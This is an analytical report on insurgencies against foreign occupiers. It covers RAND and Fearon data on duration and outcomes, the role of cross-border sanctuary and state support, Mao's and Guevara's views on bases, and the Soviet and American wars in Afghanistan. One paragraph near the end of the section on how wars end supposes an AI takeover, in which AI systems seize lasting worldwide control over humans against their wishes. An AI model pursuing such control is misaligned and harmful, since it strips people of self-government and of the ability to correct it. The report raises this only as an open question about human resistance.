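# Insurgencies against occupiers: how long they last, how they end, and what happens without outside support

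## Insurgency, occupation and sanctuary: the basic ideas

When a foreign power takes a territory by force, some of the people who live there may take up arms against it. This report examines how long they fight, how the fighting ends, and how much the result depends on help from another state. Much of the research comes from institutions that advise the armies insurgents fight against. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki of RAND, an American research organisation, compared 89 insurgencies for the intelligence branch of the US Marine Corps. The median insurgency lasted about ten years, and insurgents with a willing host across a border won far more often than those without one. RAND stresses that this is a correlation. Foreign governments may prefer to help movements that would have won anyway.

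An insurgency is a sustained armed campaign by an organised non-state group against those who govern a territory. Fidel Castro led one against the Cuban president Fulgencio Batista from 1953 to the end of 1958. An occupier is a foreign or colonial power that rules a territory by force against an organised part of its population, as Japan did in China in the late 1930s and France did in Algeria. Batista was Cuban, so Castro was not fighting an occupier. An occupier can give up the territory and survive elsewhere, which a home government usually can't do. This difference matters for reading RAND's statistics, because its 89 cases mix revolts against home governments with wars against foreign ones.

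A sanctuary is territory in another state where insurgents can rest, train and organise out of the occupier's reach. The National Liberation Front (FLN), which fought the French in Algeria, had sanctuary in Morocco, Tunisia and Libya. An internal refuge is a hiding place inside the occupied territory, such as a forest, mountain, bunker or city quarter. The Wutai Mountains in northern China were a refuge in the fight against the Japanese, and they are the communist leader Mao's usual example in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. State support means money, arms, training, intelligence or troops from another government. RAND gives the example of American help in the 1980s to the mujahideen, the Afghan fighters who opposed the Soviet Union.

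Sanctuary and state support often occur together, but they are separate. Some hosts let insurgents in but give them nothing else. Others do not want them but are too weak to keep them out, so the sanctuary is involuntary.

### What a sanctuary does

The simplest use of a sanctuary is rest. During the Greek civil war of 1945 to 1949, army columns repeatedly drove communist fighters out of their mountain positions. The fighters slipped over the border, regrouped, and returned to set up new positions, so the army had to retake much of the same ground.

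Fighters need medical care as well as rest, and it matters more to a small force than to a large one. In *Guerrilla Warfare*, the manual he drew from Castro's campaign, the Argentine revolutionary Guevara (1961) points out that if a hundred men fight ten and each side loses one, the army loses one per cent of its strength and the guerrillas lose ten per cent, and that the guerrilla takes longer to replace. A band on the move may have to risk leaving its wounded with local people. For rest and simple nursing, distance from the fighting matters more than a friendly host, and a host that ignores their presence is enough. Surgery needs a hospital, which is hard to run for foreign fighters without permission.

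The value of training abroad depends on who the recruits are. In Iraq after 2003, many insurgents had already been soldiers and weapons lay in caches across the countryside, so they could work from a garage or a farmhouse. Farmers and students who have never fired a rifle need somewhere to practise shooting for weeks without being discovered. In *Insurgency and Terrorism* (1990), which RAND quotes on this point, Bard O'Neill argued that groups without an adjoining sanctuary struggle to grow from small raids to large, sustained campaigns. A remote valley can hide a few dozen trainees, but camps for thousands are visible and last only as long as the host government tolerates them.

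Distance helps least with arms and money. Guevara called the lack of ammunition the greatest problem of a guerrilla band, and his solution was to take it from the enemy. He therefore advised guerrillas to carry the same weapons as the army and never to stake all their ammunition on an attack that might not replace it. Guerrillas without a supplier have to fight this way, but the Greek communists had Yugoslavia, which gave them weapons and training and was the route for most of their supplies. Someone in authority has to send such aid, or at least let it pass.

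A sanctuary can also keep leaders alive. Mullah Mohammad Omar, the leader of the Afghan Taliban, was still directing his movement from Quetta in Pakistan in late 2009, eight years after American and allied Afghan forces had defeated its army. That same year, the Sri Lankan army cornered Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, inside Sri Lanka, and he died as it destroyed his armed force. A leader can hide in a country that doesn't want him, but to command from there he needs couriers, visitors and cash, which attract attention, and a host that knows where he is can hand him over.

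Refugees are another source of recruits. Guevara listed the mass flight of oppressed people from other zones among the factors that decide how large a guerrilla band can grow. He meant movement within one country, but the same reasoning applies across a border, where recruits may also have their families with them, out of reach of reprisals. RAND judged that losing Pakistan would cut the Taliban off from its main recruiting grounds. Recruiting among refugees requires the host country to admit them and leave the recruiters alone, which a weak government may do without any sympathy for the cause.

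The reverse is true of diplomacy. Exiles who want to see ministers or speak at the United Nations need a government that will give them visas and a hearing, but that government can be on another continent.

If this division is roughly right, insurgents in involuntary sanctuary should do worse than those whose host accepts them, because they gain distance but little else. RAND's figures suggest this, since insurgents with involuntary sanctuary did no better than average. Of the fourteen such cases, five had no outside support and three had only a little. RAND suggests that sanctuary may matter less as safe ground than as a sign that a government is willing to help in other ways. The evidence is limited, however, because only six of the fourteen cases ended in an outright win for either side.

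The line between willing and unwilling hosts is also hard to draw. According to RAND, Syria supported, allowed, overlooked and obstructed the movement of foreign fighters into Iraq at different times between 2003 and 2009, and parts of its government probably worked against each other. Classifying Syria as either willing or unwilling is therefore a judgement call.

### Mao and Guevara on bases

Guerrilla leaders have disagreed about how much a fixed base is worth. Mao counted setting up bases among the three main functions of guerrillas, along with fighting in the enemy's rear and widening the area of the war. In May 1938 he argued that the Japanese advance would halt at some point, and that Japan would then focus on holding the territory it had taken and attack the guerrillas in earnest. The front cut the guerrillas off from the rest of China, so they would need base areas of their own to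 recover in during a long and ruthless war. Mao contrasted this approach with that of the "roving rebels" of Chinese peasant wars, who lived on the move. He wrote that no peasant war fought that way had ever succeeded, and that modern communications made the idea even more hopeless.

All of these bases lay inside occupied territory, so they were internal refuges. For a district to count as a base, Mao required the guerrillas to build an armed force, use it to defeat the enemy there, and organise the inhabitants into militias, associations and a local government that shared out the financial burden fairly. A district where they had not managed this was only a "guerrilla zone", which returned to the occupier's control whenever they left. Mountains were the best place for a base. On the plains, small units could use the tall summer crops as cover, but Mao expected the larger formations to move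 into the hills when the Japanese attacked.

His theory applied only where guerrillas had a large territory to operate in and the enemy had too few troops to occupy it. China was vast and Japan was short of soldiers, but he thought small countries like Belgium had little or no chance of this kind of war. He also assumed that China still had regular armies in the field, and he expected to recover the lost territory only when they launched a general counter-offensive. So his guerrillas had a state behind them, although it lay across a front line rather than a border.

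RAND treats Guevara as the outlier on bases, and parts of his book support this. He called mobility the fundamental characteristic of a guerrilla band. In open country he wanted bands of ten to fifteen men who could walk 30 to 50 kilometres in a night, attack for a few minutes and then get far away. He also distrusted foreign hosts. In a passage RAND quotes, he warned guerrillas not to expect unconditional help from a government that lets them use its territory, whether out of friendship or negligence, and told them to behave there as if they were in a hostile camp.

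But Mao and Guevara were closer than this suggests. Guevara also wrote that it was essential to keep a strong base of operations and to strengthen it throughout the war. In mountains or dense forest, he expected the band to dig in, set up workshops, hospitals and training centres, and operate no more than five or six hours' march from safety. Mao called the ability to move the distinctive feature of a guerrilla unit. They seem to have disagreed mainly about what has to exist before the fighting can spread. Mao's base is a population that the guerrillas have organised and govern, while Guevara starts with a place the army can't reach, from which a small band can bring about the conditions for revolution by fighting. Guevara's approach became known as the foco theory, and the French writer Régis Debray pushed its case for mobility further.

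The foco has a poor record. Marc Becker, in his 1998 introduction to Guevara's book, describes a failure in Peru in 1965 and Guevara's own failure in Bolivia in 1967. Guevara chose Bolivia largely for its location. The Guaraní Indians in the area of jungle where he set up had received land from a government reform and had little quarrel with the army. He had also fallen out with the Bolivian Communist Party, which might have helped him. Soldiers captured him on October 8, 1967 and executed him the next day.

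Guevara lacked both local support and a secure base in Bolivia, so his defeat there doesn't show whether Mao was right about bases. A fixed camp might have fallen sooner, because the people around him had no reason to protect him.

The one success, Cuba, fits O'Neill's view that insurgents without a sanctuary have to hope that the government and its army falter. The United States withdrew its support for Batista's government in March 1958. That summer his army of 30,000 to 40,000 failed to destroy perhaps 300 full-time fighters, and mass desertions followed.

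Guevara's warning about hosts has held up better than his foco theory. In July 1949 the Yugoslav leader, Tito, closed his border to the Greek communists, who had sided with the Soviet Union in its quarrel with him. The war ended later that year. The closure was not the only cause, since RAND also cites a much improved Greek army and the insurgents' decision to hold ground in conventional battles. But the insurgents did lose their main source of supplies because of a dispute between two other governments. Guevara's advice was sound for guerrillas who have a host, but it gives no reason to think that guerrillas do well without one.

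### How a case ends

An insurgency ends in one of three ways. The government wins if it destroys the insurgents' fighting force or their political organisation. The insurgents win if they overthrow the government, break away with territory of their own, or force a political upheaval by other means. In a mixed outcome, the two sides settle or reach a stalemate, and neither gets all it wanted. RAND counted 28 government wins, 26 insurgent wins and 19 mixed outcomes. Another 16 cases were still running or had no clear ending when it collected the data in 2006. The 54 outright wins are the decided cases, and win-loss ratios usually include only these.

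The categories rest partly on opinion, because each researcher in RAND's study judged the outcomes of his or her own cases. If a government pardons the rebels and their party then enters parliament, RAND would tend to call the outcome mixed, because the government survived and made concessions, but the rebels might well call it a victory.

The end of an insurgency is also hard to date, especially when the insurgents lose. A losing government tends to collapse quickly, so an insurgent victory usually has a recognisable final year, but a losing insurgency fades. Gordon McCormick and two colleagues, whose 2006 work on endings RAND draws on, observed that by the time such a war is over, many people assume it ended long before. Some wars that appear to be over have not ended. Peru crushed the Shining Path, a Maoist movement, in 1992, but it was active again ten years later. A researcher recording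 the outcome in 1995 would have listed a government win, while one doing so in 2005 would have had to decide whether the renewed activity belonged to the same war or a new one.

Other movements lose the fighting and get what they wanted anyway. Britain had put down the Mau Mau rising in Kenya well before the end of the 1950s, but by 1963 it had left. France defeated the FLN militarily, and Algeria still became independent. Some analysts argue that the Vietcong guerrillas in South Vietnam had collapsed by 1972. The communists still won three years later, when North Vietnam, which had backed the guerrillas, overthrew the southern government. Whether the insurgency caused the later result is a separate question in each case, and it is probably hardest to answer for Kenya. But anyone judging by battles alone would have got the outcome wrong in all three. The risk of this mistake is greater with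 occupiers, because they can win the war and then decide that the territory isn't worth keeping.

Almost all of this assumes that there are several governments, at least one of them beyond the occupier's control. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human societies against human wishes, might remove that condition. If the control were worldwide, insurgents would have no foreign territory to retreat to and no foreign government to ask for help. It is also unclear what withdrawal would mean for such an occupier. How humans could resist in that situation is an open question, and the closest historical evidence comes from movements that fought without the support of any state.

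## How long insurgencies last and how they end

### Which wars RAND counted

RAND's ten-year median depends on which wars it included. RAND started from Fearon and Laitin's (2003) list of 127 conflicts since 1945. To be listed, a conflict had to be between a state and an organised group, with at least 1,000 people killed in total, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 on each side. The last condition excluded massacres in which the victims had no effective way to fight back.

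RAND then removed 51 conflicts, many of them closer to coups or riots than to insurgencies. It added eleven that had passed 1,000 deaths after the original list stopped in 1999, along with Namibia and the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla movement in Uruguay. It also split one Philippine war into two and merged two Tibetan entries into one. The final list had 89 conflicts.

Dropping the 51 made the typical insurgency look longer, because almost half of them lasted less than two years and all but nine ended within six. Some were clearly a different kind of event, such as the Argentine coup of 1955. Others look much more like insurgencies, including the armed resistance to Soviet rule in the Baltic states and western Ukraine.

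The death threshold probably matters more for who seems to win. RAND writes that most insurgencies fail, yet its count is almost even, at 28 government wins to 26 insurgent wins. Both can be true, because a group that the police break up in its first months never reaches the 1,000 deaths needed to be counted. Guevara's last campaign, in Bolivia, for example, is not among the 89 cases or the 51 omissions. The roughly even odds therefore apply to groups that were already strong enough to fight a serious war.

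The threshold also excludes some long campaigns. ETA, the Basque separatist group, fought the Spanish state for decades but caused too few deaths to qualify. Including low-level campaigns like ETA's would raise the median duration, though it's hard to say by how much without a list of them.

### The median, and the wars that had not ended

RAND's table shows how many of the 89 insurgencies were still active every two years, up to forty years. After ten years, 46 were still active, just over half, and after twelve years, 37 were. Half of the insurgencies had therefore ended soon after the ten-year mark.

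This count is flawed because sixteen of the wars were still going on when RAND collected its data in 2006. The insurgency in southern Thailand, for example, began in 2004, so it drops out of the table at two years even though it had not ended. Statisticians call this censoring. Treating unfinished wars as if they had ended makes wars look too short. Leaving them out also makes wars look too short, because a long war is more likely than a short one to be unfinished on any given date. It would exclude, for example, the war fought by the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, since 1963.

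Researchers usually account for unfinished wars with a life table. The table shows, for each two-year interval, what share of the wars still under observation continued through it. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the proportion of wars that last that long. An unfinished war counts in full until the interval in which observation of it ends, where by convention it counts as half a war.

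In the first two years, 11 of the 89 wars ended and one left the data unfinished. Each unfinished war counts as half, so the share that ended is 11 out of 88.5, or 12.4 per cent, and 87.6 per cent continued. In the next two years, nine of the remaining 77 ended and three left the data unfinished. The share that ended is 9 out of 75.5, so 88.1 per cent continued. Multiplying the two shares that continued gives 77 per cent of wars lasting to year four. The later steps work the same way.

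| Years since the start | Active at the start of the step | Ended | Left unfinished | Share of wars lasting to the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 89 | 11 | 1 | 88% |
| 2–4 | 77 | 9 | 3 | 77% |
| 4–6 | 65 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 6–8 | 58 | 5 | 1 | 65% |
| 8–10 | 52 | 6 | 0 | 57% |
| 10–12 | 46 | 9 | 0 | 46% |

The median length is about eleven years, within a range of ten to twelve, so RAND's figure of ten is slightly low, but not by enough to matter. The difference is small because only seven of the sixteen unfinished wars had lasted less than ten years when the data ended. Those seven began between 1999 and 2004. The other nine had already lasted at least fourteen years, so they are longer than the median whenever they end.

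RAND adds that an insurgency that reaches a turning point at around ten years typically takes until year sixteen to fade out. The table is consistent with this, since half of the 46 wars active at ten years had ended by sixteen. None of the 21 wars still active at sixteen years ended in the next two, and RAND concludes that a war that lasts this long is unlikely to end quickly. But two years without an ending among 21 wars could easily be chance.

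### Why other studies find shorter wars

Other researchers have found lower figures from much the same history. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, looked at 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Their median length was 5.5 years and their mean 8.8, but he called these numbers misleading because 25 of the wars, including the six longest, were still going on. To correct for this, he fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model of durations in which the chance of ending can rise or fall over time. This raised the median to 7.1 years and the mean to 11.1.

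That is still about four years below the life-table median for RAND's cases. Coups and popular revolutions account for much of the difference. Fearon's list includes 22 of them, with a median length of 2.1 years, while RAND excluded many of the same conflicts. Without those 22, Fearon's estimated median is 9.0 years and his mean is 12.9.

Start dates probably explain some of the rest. Fearon dates a war from the first year with 100 deaths, or from a violent event that led to it. RAND dates it from when the insurgents formed their organisation. Fearon's start date is therefore usually later. It is 1958 for Castro's war in Cuba, compared with RAND's 1953, 1945 rather than 1934 for the Chinese civil war, and 1983 rather than 1976 for the Tamil Tigers. RAND's is occasionally later. Fearon dates the fighting in north-east India from 1952, while RAND's case begins in 1975.

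Deciding when a war ended is no easier. Fearon counts a war as over only if there is a military victory, wholesale demobilisation, or a truce or peace agreement, followed by at least two years of peace. In north-east India and the southern Philippines, several years could pass with little killing and no agreement. Whether such a war has ended depends partly on what the fighters intend to do next, and Fearon concedes that some of these cases will always be disputable.

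All of these figures are far above the median for wars between states, which was just under three months in the same period, according to Fearon and Laitin. The number of civil wars in progress also grew, because on Fearon's figures about 2.3 began each year and only 1.85 ended. By 1999 the average war in progress had been running for almost sixteen years. Long wars are overrepresented in that average because short ones soon end and drop out of the count, so it is not a good estimate of how long a new insurgency will last.

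Fearon also looked at whether wars get harder to end as they age. In the raw data, the chance of a war ending falls slightly with each passing year, but the trend reversed once he allowed for the type of war. Coups end quickly and leave the sample. The remaining wars include types that tended to be long from the start, such as those between a minority on a country's edge and state-backed settlers on its land, or those in which rebels fund themselves with opium, diamonds or coca. The early exit of short wars could also explain why RAND found quick endings rare after sixteen years.

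*Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013), a later RAND study, avoided censoring by using only insurgencies that had both begun and ended since World War II, 71 in all. Every length is exact, but the study leaves out the wars still being fought, which had proved hardest to finish. Lengths from the two RAND studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### What counts as a win

*Paths to Victory* also classifies each case as a win for either the insurgents or the counterinsurgents. The 2010 study classified 19 of its 73 finished cases as mixed. If each of those had to be assigned a winner, the government's total could be anywhere from 28 to 47 wins out of 73. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study treated mixed outcomes.

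Wars that end in negotiation are also hard to classify. RAND reports that 40 of its finished cases ended through negotiations, but in more than half of these one side still won outright. France negotiated its departure from Algeria, for example, and the FLN got the independence it had fought for. A researcher who classifies wars by whether the parties signed an agreement would still count Algeria as a settlement.

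In *Civil war termination*, Fearon and Laitin (2008) proposed looking instead at whether the rebels gained control of the government or region they were fighting for. They applied this rule to 119 finished conflicts from a different list, compiled by the Political Instability Task Force. Rebels who wanted the central government took it in one case in four, and governments defeated them more than twice as often. Actual power-sharing was rare. Rebels who wanted control of a region did better, at least in gaining more autonomy.

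In RAND's study, insurgents won 26 of 73 finished cases, or a little over a third. The two studies use different lists of conflicts and different definitions, which seems enough to explain the gap between a quarter and a third. Both suggest that insurgents who reach this scale of fighting win a substantial minority of the time.

### Do insurgents win by holding out?

A common view is that time favours the insurgent. David Galula, a French officer who wrote a standard work on counterinsurgency, argued that insurgents can accept a long war because it costs them much less than it costs their opponents. Thomas Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, argued about Iraq in 2004 that the insurgents did not have to win, only to keep fighting until the coalition gave up and went home.

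In RAND's data, insurgent victories tended to come sooner than government victories. Half of the insurgent wins came within eight years, while the median government win took between ten and twelve. If insurgents generally won by surviving, their victories should have taken longer than the government's. RAND concludes that surviving is not enough to win, and that governments may even do slightly better as time goes on.

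A more direct test is to ask how wars ended if the insurgents had already lasted a long time. The survivor table gives these results:

| Outcome | All 73 finished cases | The 37 that lasted ten years | The 14 that lasted sixteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government win | 38% | 46% | 50% |
| Insurgent win | 36% | 35% | 29% |
| Mixed outcome | 26% | 19% | 21% |

Insurgents who had held out for ten years were no more likely to win than insurgents at the start. The government's share rises, but none of these changes reaches the roughly 20 percentage points that, by RAND's rule of thumb, are needed to rule out chance in samples of this size. The table also excludes nine wars that had passed ten years and were still unfinished in 2006. So these figures are not good evidence that time favours either side.

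Fearon and Laitin's 2008 model shows how this could happen. In each period of fighting, an outside shock lets the government win with probability p_G or the rebels win with probability p_R. The shock might be a foreign power entering or abandoning the war, or a collapse in one side's will to fight. The stalemate continues with the remaining probability, p = 1 − p_G − p_R, so the expected length of the war is 1/(1 − p) periods.

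Suppose that each year the government has a 6 per cent chance of a shock that wins it the war, and the rebels have a 4 per cent chance. The stalemate then has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each year, and the war lasts ten years on average. The rebels eventually win four times in ten. If the war is still going in its twentieth year, their chance of eventually winning is the same as it was in the first, because a long war only means that no shock has come yet. Rebels have to hold out to benefit from a lucky shock, but holding out does not improve the odds that the shock will favour them.

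The model also offers a reason why the two sides don't simply settle. Each of them fears that a power-sharing deal would break down, and that whoever seized full control would then kill or imprison the other. Both prefer a deal to war only if

2c ≥ pd + k(1 − pδ).

Here c is the cost to each side of a period of fighting, d is the harm the loser suffers in each period after defeat, k is the cost to the winner of eliminating the loser, and δ is how much the sides care about the next period compared with this one. A larger d makes the condition harder to satisfy. Fearon and Laitin checked the argument against accounts of 30 randomly chosen wars. They found fairly strong support for the idea that changes in foreign intervention commonly end wars, and some support for the idea that changes of leadership do.

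But the model describes two sides that must live in the same country, and for an occupier d may be small. French politicians did not face prison or death if Algeria became independent. An occupier is therefore probably more willing to leave than a home government is to hand over power, and can perhaps be worn down in a way that a home government cannot. Hammes was writing about foreign troops, but RAND's test combines wars against them with wars against home governments, so it could miss an effect that exists only for occupiers.

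### The wars against occupiers

RAND does not report insurgencies against occupiers separately, but fourteen of its cases fit that category well. The lengths below use RAND's dates, except that the second Afghan war runs to 2021 because it had no end date in 2006. The results for Kenya, Namibia, East Timor and the three Portuguese colonies are RAND's. The others are based on how each war ended.

| War and occupier | Dates | Years | How it ended | Result |
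|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indochina (France) | 1946–1954 | 8 | France left after its defeat at Dien Bien Phu | Insurgent win |
| Malaya (Britain) | 1948–1960 | 12 | Britain and its local allies broke the communist guerrillas | Government win |
| Kenya (Britain) | 1952–1956 | 4 | Britain crushed the Mau Mau rising | Government win |
| Algeria (France) | 1954–1962 | 8 | France won most of the fighting but conceded independence | Insurgent win |
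| Tibet (China) | 1959–1974 | 15 | Armed resistance ceased and China kept control | Government win |
| Namibia (South Africa) | 1960–1989 | 29 | South Africa agreed to independence | Insurgent win |
| Angola (Portugal) | 1962–1974 | 12 | Portugal withdrew after a coup at home | Insurgent win |
| Guinea-Bissau (Portugal) | 1962–1974 | 12 | The same | Insurgent win |
| Mozambique (Portugal) | 1962–1974 | 12 | The same | Insurgent win |
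| Western Sahara (Morocco) | 1975–1991 | 16 | A ceasefire left Morocco holding most of the territory | Mixed |
| East Timor (Indonesia) | 1975–2000 | 25 | Indonesia left after a vote for independence | Mixed |
| Cambodia (Vietnam) | 1978–1992 | 14 | Vietnam withdrew and the factions signed a peace agreement | Mixed |
| Afghanistan (Soviet Union) | 1978–1992 | 14 | Soviet troops left, and the government they had backed fell | Insurgent win |
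| Afghanistan (United States and allies) | 2001–2021 | 20 | Foreign troops left and the Taliban took Kabul | Insurgent win |

The wars against occupiers had a median length of 13 years. Insurgents won eight of them and occupiers won three, whereas in RAND's full set governments won slightly more often than insurgents. Occupiers therefore seem to have done much worse than governments in general, and their wars were if anything a little longer.

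The choice of wars for the table is debatable. The table excludes Iraq after 2003 because the war there began against an occupier but turned largely into a fight among Iraqis. A case could be made for including Eritrea's 33-year war against Ethiopia or the two-year first Chechen war against Russia, but adding both would leave the median at 13 years.

The three Portuguese wars are a bigger problem, because a single event ended them all. In April 1974, army officers overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon, and the new government gave up the colonies. If the three wars count as one, the insurgents' lead shrinks to six wins against three and the median rises to 14 years. The coup was the kind of shock Fearon and Laitin have in mind, but the insurgents had helped create the conditions for it. They had lasted twelve years, and the officers were tired of fighting in Africa. This is roughly how Hammes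 expected endurance to work, though one coup can't show how often it happens.

RAND's dates also make some occupations look longer than they were. Its Namibian war starts in 1960, when the main independence movement was founded, although the fighting began in 1966. Its first Afghan war starts before the Soviet invasion of December 1979 and continues for three years after the last Soviet soldiers left in 1989. Its Cambodian war also continues after Vietnam withdrew in 1989. Counting only the years of fighting in Namibia and the years foreign troops were in Afghanistan and Cambodia lowers the median to 12 years.

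The cases that RAND dropped could change the figure more. They include four revolts against French rule, in Madagascar, Tunisia, Morocco and Cameroon, and the four Soviet borderland wars. By RAND's dates, each lasted between one and five years. Adding all eight to the table would lower the median to ten years. Fearon used a fuller version of the original list, which may be why he found anti-colonial wars relatively brief. RAND also dropped West Papua's war against Indonesia, which began in 1965 and had no end date. Adding it as well would raise the median back to 12. With so few cases, the median can only be placed at roughly ten to fourteen years.

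The win rate needs even more caution, partly because it reflects how the fighting ended, and occupiers often left regardless, as Britain did in Kenya. Britain granted Malaya independence in 1957, three years before the war there ended. Vietnam and Indonesia withdrew after mixed outcomes. Occupiers eventually left twelve of the fourteen territories, and only China and Morocco stayed. Insurgents can't take credit for all of these departures, since European empires were also giving up colonies where nobody had taken up arms.

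Similarly, across RAND's whole set of cases, insurgents who fought for independence or majority rule won eight times and lost once, which RAND attributes in large part to the spirit of the post-war years. Those who sought to secede from an existing state, or to gain autonomy within it, won six times and lost thirteen. The same divide appears among the occupiers. China, Morocco and Indonesia each annexed a neighbouring territory, and the insurgents did not win outright against any of them. Although three cases are very few, the record of secessionist wars may be a better guide than the record of overseas colonies when an occupier claims neighbouring land as its own.

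The second Afghan war shows how badly these patterns can predict the outcome of a single war. RAND built a score from the features of its finished wars and applied it to the sixteen unfinished ones. The results suggested that governments would probably win fourteen and get a mixed outcome in two. None, including Afghanistan's, pointed to an insurgent victory. The score took account of state support for the insurgents, but RAND had left out intervention by foreign forces on the government's side because too few of its wars involved any. The Afghan government depended on such forces and fell to the Taliban as those forces left.

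## Afghanistan: two occupations and a sanctuary in Pakistan

Two foreign armies occupied Afghanistan between 1979 and 2021, and Pakistan sheltered the insurgents who fought each of them. Both armies withdrew, and the governments they had supported fell to the insurgents, the first three years after the withdrawal and the second before the last foreign troops had left. In both wars the insurgents had a sanctuary and the government depended on foreign money, so the outcomes alone can't show which mattered more.

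### The Soviet war

The Soviet Union invaded in December 1979 to rescue a communist government that had taken power in a coup the year before and was losing the countryside. US President Jimmy Carter signed a secret order to send the mujahideen light weapons. According to Global Issues' *Anatomy of a Victory*, the aim was only to harass the Soviet army, because few officials thought anyone could drive it out.

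American spending was modest at first and then rose steeply. MERIP, in *The CIA in Afghanistan* (1986), cautioned that reliable figures were scarce, so all of these amounts are approximate:

| Period | American money for the mujahideen |
|---|---|
| Mid-1979, before the invasion | $0.7 million |
| 1980–1982 | $20–30 million a year |
| 1983 | $50 million |
| 1985 | $250 million |
| 1986 | $470 million |
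| 1987 | $630 million |

Saudi Arabia matched the American contribution. Eighteen months into the war, The New Republic put the whole programme, which also involved China, Egypt and Pakistan, at more than $100 million. Its later growth reflected a change in American aims. By early 1983, officials who wanted to make the war as damaging as possible for Moscow had prevailed over those who would have settled for a negotiated Soviet withdrawal.

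The CIA provided funds, some of the weapons and general supervision, but Pakistan's main intelligence service, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), ran the programme day to day and dealt with the fighters. Most of the cargo came by sea to Karachi. ISI stored it, moved it towards the border and handed it to seven Sunni resistance parties based in Peshawar. The parties passed it on to their commanders inside Afghanistan. A commander who wanted regular supplies had to join one of the parties, and ISI decided how much each party received.

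Pakistan could therefore influence who led the resistance. ISI favoured Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, a hard-line Islamist, according to War on the Rocks' *The Anti-Taliban Resistance Has Survived. Can It Win?* Iran backed Shia parties outside the Peshawar alliance. Saudi Arabia preferred Abdul Rasul Sayyaf and gave him hundreds of millions of dollars on top of his CIA aid, according to Mother Jones' *Your Tax Dollars at War* (2009). In July 1989 Hekmatyar's men ambushed and killed 30 fighters loyal to Ahmad Shah Massoud, the leading commander in the north-east. Foreign backers armed these rival groups, though they probably didn't create the rivalries.

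By the late 1980s more than three million Afghans lived in Pakistan, many of them in refugee camps near the border. They usually had to register with one of the seven parties to get rations, and the parties could then recruit among them. A man could fight for a season and return to a family that the Soviet army couldn't reach. Soviet bombing hurt the guerrillas inside Afghanistan by emptying many of the villages that had fed and hidden them, but it also sent more people to the camps.

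Soviet commanders tried several ways to close the border. Aircraft scattered small mines over the mountain passes, special forces flew in by helicopter to ambush supply caravans, and the Afghan government paid border tribes to block the caravans. In April 1986 Afghan and Soviet troops captured Zhawar, a mujahideen supply base in caves near the border. The troops left almost at once, and the mujahideen soon reopened the base.

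The Soviet Union had too few troops in Afghanistan to seal the border with Pakistan, which runs for about 2,400 kilometres, much of it through mountains. In November 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told the Politburo that 50,000 soldiers were trying to seal Afghanistan's border and could not block every route. Even if all of them had been on the Pakistani frontier, there would have been only about twenty men per kilometre, before allowing for rest, supply and reserves. Soviet and Afghan aircraft bombed Pakistani border areas, and Afghan agents set off bombs in Pakistani cities. The sanctuary remained safe partly because invading Pakistan would have risked a war with its ally, the United States.

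Akhromeyev was equally pessimistic about the rest of the country. He said that his troops could take any place they wanted, but that the enemy came back when the troops left, and that the government had lost the struggle for the people. Sealing the border would not have solved that problem, though it would have left the guerrillas with far fewer weapons.

At the same meeting the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said that he wanted the army out within two years. The Stinger, a portable American anti-aircraft missile, may have strengthened his case for withdrawal, but it can't have been the original reason, despite a popular account that credits it. The mujahideen first fired Stingers in September 1986, about a year after Gorbachev had told his colleagues that he meant to leave. He also wanted better relations with the West and money for reform at home, and the war hindered both.

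In April 1988 Afghanistan and Pakistan signed accords in Geneva, promising not to interfere in each other's affairs. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, but arms kept crossing the border from Pakistan. Many foreign observers expected the Afghan president, Mohammad Najibullah, to fall within months. In March 1989 the mujahideen attacked Jalalabad, a city close to their bases in Pakistan, and failed to take it. Najibullah was still receiving Soviet food, fuel and weapons worth perhaps $3 billion a year, and he used this aid to keep militias on his side.

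This lasted until the Soviet Union was collapsing. In September 1991 Moscow and Washington agreed to stop arming either side from the start of 1992. Najibullah soon ran short of fuel for his aircraft and money for his militias. Abdul Rashid Dostum, his strongest militia commander in the north, changed sides, and the government fell in April 1992.

The sanctuary helped the mujahideen outlast the Soviet army. It was not enough to defeat the government that the army left behind, even in the three years after Soviet troops left. The arms cut-off applied to both sides, but Najibullah needed foreign help more than his enemies did.

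### The Taliban's return

The Taliban emerged from the civil war that followed and took Kabul in 1996 with help from Pakistan. In late 2001 the United States and its Afghan allies overthrew them for sheltering al-Qaeda, the group behind the September 11 attacks. Many survivors crossed into Pakistan. Some leaders regrouped around Quetta, in the south-west, while others went to the tribal areas, a mountainous border region that the Pakistani state governed only loosely.

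Some of them had used this sanctuary before. Jalaluddin Haqqani, whose men had defended Zhawar against the Soviet Union and its allies, moved to the tribal area of North Waziristan. His family's network, which already had religious schools, contacts and supply routes there from the 1980s, became one of the most effective parts of the new insurgency.

By 2006 the Taliban, who had been fleeing the country five years earlier, were again fighting a large war. According to American military figures, suicide attacks rose from 27 in 2005 to 139 in 2006, and the number of roadside bombs roughly doubled to 1,677. In September 2006, several hundred Taliban dug in west of Kandahar and fought a conventional battle against NATO troops, which they lost.

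The Taliban recovered partly because of the sanctuary in Pakistan, but also because the United States had turned its attention to Iraq and kept relatively few troops in Afghanistan. In the south, some of the strongmen who returned to power in 2001 used foreign troops against their personal rivals and seized land, which led people who had accepted the new government to side with the Taliban.

How much Pakistan helped the Taliban is disputed, but there is strong evidence that it tolerated them. In March 2016 Sartaj Aziz, who advised Pakistan's prime minister on foreign affairs, told an audience in Washington that Taliban leaders and their families lived in Pakistan and received medical treatment there. He gave this as one reason Pakistan had some influence over them. Two months later an American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, on a road in the Pakistani province of Balochistan,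 and officials found a Pakistani passport at the scene. The Taliban also had a sanctuary in Quetta, a garrison city with an army staff college. Pakistan could plausibly say that it was too weak to clear North Waziristan, but that is hard to believe of Quetta, so it almost certainly allowed the sanctuary there by choice.

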